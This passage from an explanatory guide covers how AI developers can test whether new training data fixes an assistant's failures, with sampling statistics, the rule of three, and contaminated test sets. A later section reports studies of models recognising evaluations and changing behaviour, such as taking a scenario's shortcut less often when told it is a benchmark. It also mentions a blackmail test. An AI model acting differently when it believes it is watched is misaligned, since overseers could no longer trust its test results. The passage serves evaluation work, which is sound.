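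effective size ≈ f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

Suppose a large company has collected 100 million of its billion conversations, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.1, and the effective size is 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.000025), or about 4,400. If the true failure rate is 2%, the rate estimated from the collection will be off by about 0.2 percentage points. The standard formula for a random sample of 100 million would give a typical error about 150 times smaller. Meng warns that the more data people have, the more confident they become in a wrong estimate.

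His main example is the 2016 American presidential election, in which Trump voters were slightly less likely than others to report their choice to a large survey. The estimate of ρ from that survey was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would have been as accurate as answers from about 400 people chosen at random.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the collection alone, because everything in it was included. Meng could calculate it only after the votes were counted. The developer can estimate ρ by drawing a random sample and comparing its average with the collection's. The developer has to do this for each quantity, because a log may give a good estimate of how long messages are and a poor one of how often the assistant fails. Meng's result also applies only to averages, so it doesn't mean that a model would learn as much from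 4,400 conversations as from 100 million.

The best source for a random sample is the assistant's own traffic. The developer can give every conversation a known chance of selection, set that chance higher in cells with few conversations, and weight the results to correct for the difference. Privacy limits which conversations it can read, because some customers won't have agreed to a review and contracts with business customers may forbid one. If people with medical questions opt out more often than others, the sample will underrepresent them, and ρ may no longer be close to zero. The developer should report the share of each cell's conversations that it couldn't sample.

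No such sample exists for uses that haven't begun, such as giving the developer's assistant an unattended task in Swahili. Safety testers have the same difficulty. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks for which companies probably don't use models yet. The developer can start with tasks written by people who would use the feature, then release the feature to a small random group of customers and review what happens before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a broader combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke failures.

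### Four checks in order

The developer can check a repair in four steps, each of which costs more than the one before.

1. **The new examples belong to the intended cell.** Reviewers who don't know where the examples are meant to go sort them into cells. If 30 of 100 conversations bought for the ordering tool end up in plain chat, because the customer never wanted to order anything, the cell is still short. The developer can also delete the new examples and score the data again, as in GoalCover's removal test.
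2. **Behaviour improves in that cell.** The developer trains two copies of the assistant that differ only in the new examples, then sends both the same probes. If it compared the new version with last month's instead, it couldn't separate the effect of the examples from that of other changes.
3. **Nothing worsens in other cells.** The developer probes all 240 cells, including harmless requests that the assistant might now refuse. Some cells will look worse by chance, so it sends fresh probes to those before acting.
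4. **An untouched test set agrees.** This set comes from a source that nobody used for choosing, writing or checking the new examples. The developer uses it only on a version that has passed the other checks.

### No failures in 300 probes

Suppose the new version passes 300 independent probes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n probes without a failure, this upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a limit of 10% for 30 probes. A single failure in 300 probes raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

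An occupancy estimate gives the chance that a cell has the failure, while the rule of three puts an upper limit on how often the failure happens there. The limit applies only to requests like the probes. If the pharmacists who wrote the training examples also wrote the 300 probes, the 1% limit covers only questions they would think of. If the probes are a random sample of last month's requests in the cell, it covers all of that month's requests there.

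Testing every cell this thoroughly would take 72,000 probes. The developer could send 300 probes to each cell where a failure might injure someone or cost them money, and 30 to each of the others.

### When failures guide collection

A test loses value when the developer uses its failures to decide what to collect. Suppose the assistant fails on 10% of the requests in a cell, and these failures come from 200 rare kinds of request that each make up 0.05% of the total. A test of 300 random requests will produce about 30 failures, from about 28 of the 200 kinds. The developer writes examples for these 28 kinds, which fixes them completely. The assistant now passes every request in the same test, so by the rule of three its failure rate appears to be below 1%. But it still fails on the other 172 kinds, so the true rate is 8.6%.

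Linnenbrink and colleagues warn of a similar problem, data leakage, when ecologists use the same test to choose a model and to report its accuracy. They recommend a separate test set. Training an AI model directly on test cases has the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a near-perfect result on the blackmail test after training on similar scenarios, but that result was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

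The developer should therefore keep the untouched set separate from a working set, which it can read and learn from freely. Once it uses a failure from the untouched set to choose new examples, that set becomes part of the working set and the developer needs a new untouched set. A random sample of traffic is easy to replace each month, but tests for features that nobody uses yet are harder to replace, so the developer should pay for several sets of those at the start and open one at a time.

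### Models that recognise a test

The assistant may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models recognise tests, notes that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared tests with real use for six models at OpenAI. During long tasks, the models had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a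 wrong purpose for the test.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models often said they were in a test, with little effect on their behaviour. But on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported a large effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In a scenario that tempts a model to take a shortcut, Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the scenario was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one scenario, and peralice calls it tentative.

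Anthropic's figures also suggest that the problem is growing. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises the company for not estimating whether this made the model look better or worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

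The developer can run its probes with and without a sentence stating that they are a test. A large difference in the results would be a reason to distrust them, but a small one wouldn't show that they are reliable, because the assistant may recognise the probes as tests without being told. If the developer has traffic, it should also compare the failure rate on its probes with the rate in a random sample of similar real conversations. If the rates differ, it should rely on the real conversations and find out what makes the probes look artificial. Invented names, tidy spelling and customers who provide every detail in the first message are probably common signs.

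### When to stop collecting

The developer should decide what result counts as success before running the first test. Otherwise, it will be tempted to keep testing new versions until one passes. If every version fails on 1% of requests, each has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 probes without a failure. After ten versions, there is about a 40% chance that at least one has passed.

The team should stop buying examples for a cell when the assistant meets the limit on the untouched set, or when the same money would reduce failures more in a different cell.

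The developer may need to collect less new test data than it expects. Matutini and colleagues arranged surveys of 263 extra sites to fill gaps in their external data. For most species, these surveys were unnecessary once they strictly filtered the volunteers' data. But professionals found the common frog at only two of the 132 sites they surveyed, too few to test a model of a rare species. By analogy, the developer could first remove duplicates and machine translations from its existing test conversations, then pay for new ones only in cells left with too few.

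Suppose the developer decides that the assistant may order a medicine in Swahili without asking about allergies at most 1% of the time. After the first 96 new examples, failures on 300 working probes fall from 120 to 24. A second batch of 100 reduces them to three, and a third batch leaves them at three. The developer stops buying general examples and reads the three failures. In all of them, a parent is ordering for a child and the assistant has asked only about the parent's allergies. The developer adds 20 examples of parents ordering for children, then tests the assistant on an untouched set of 300 requests written by a third pharmacist. The assistant makes no mistakes, so its failure rate is below about 1% for requests like those.

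The developer then releases the new version. Only 150 Swahili-speaking customers a month order medicines through the assistant and agree to a review. Reviewers read all 150 conversations from the first month and find no failures, which puts the limit at 2%. A second month without a failure would lower it to 1%, but the count starts again if the developer retrains the assistant in the meantime.
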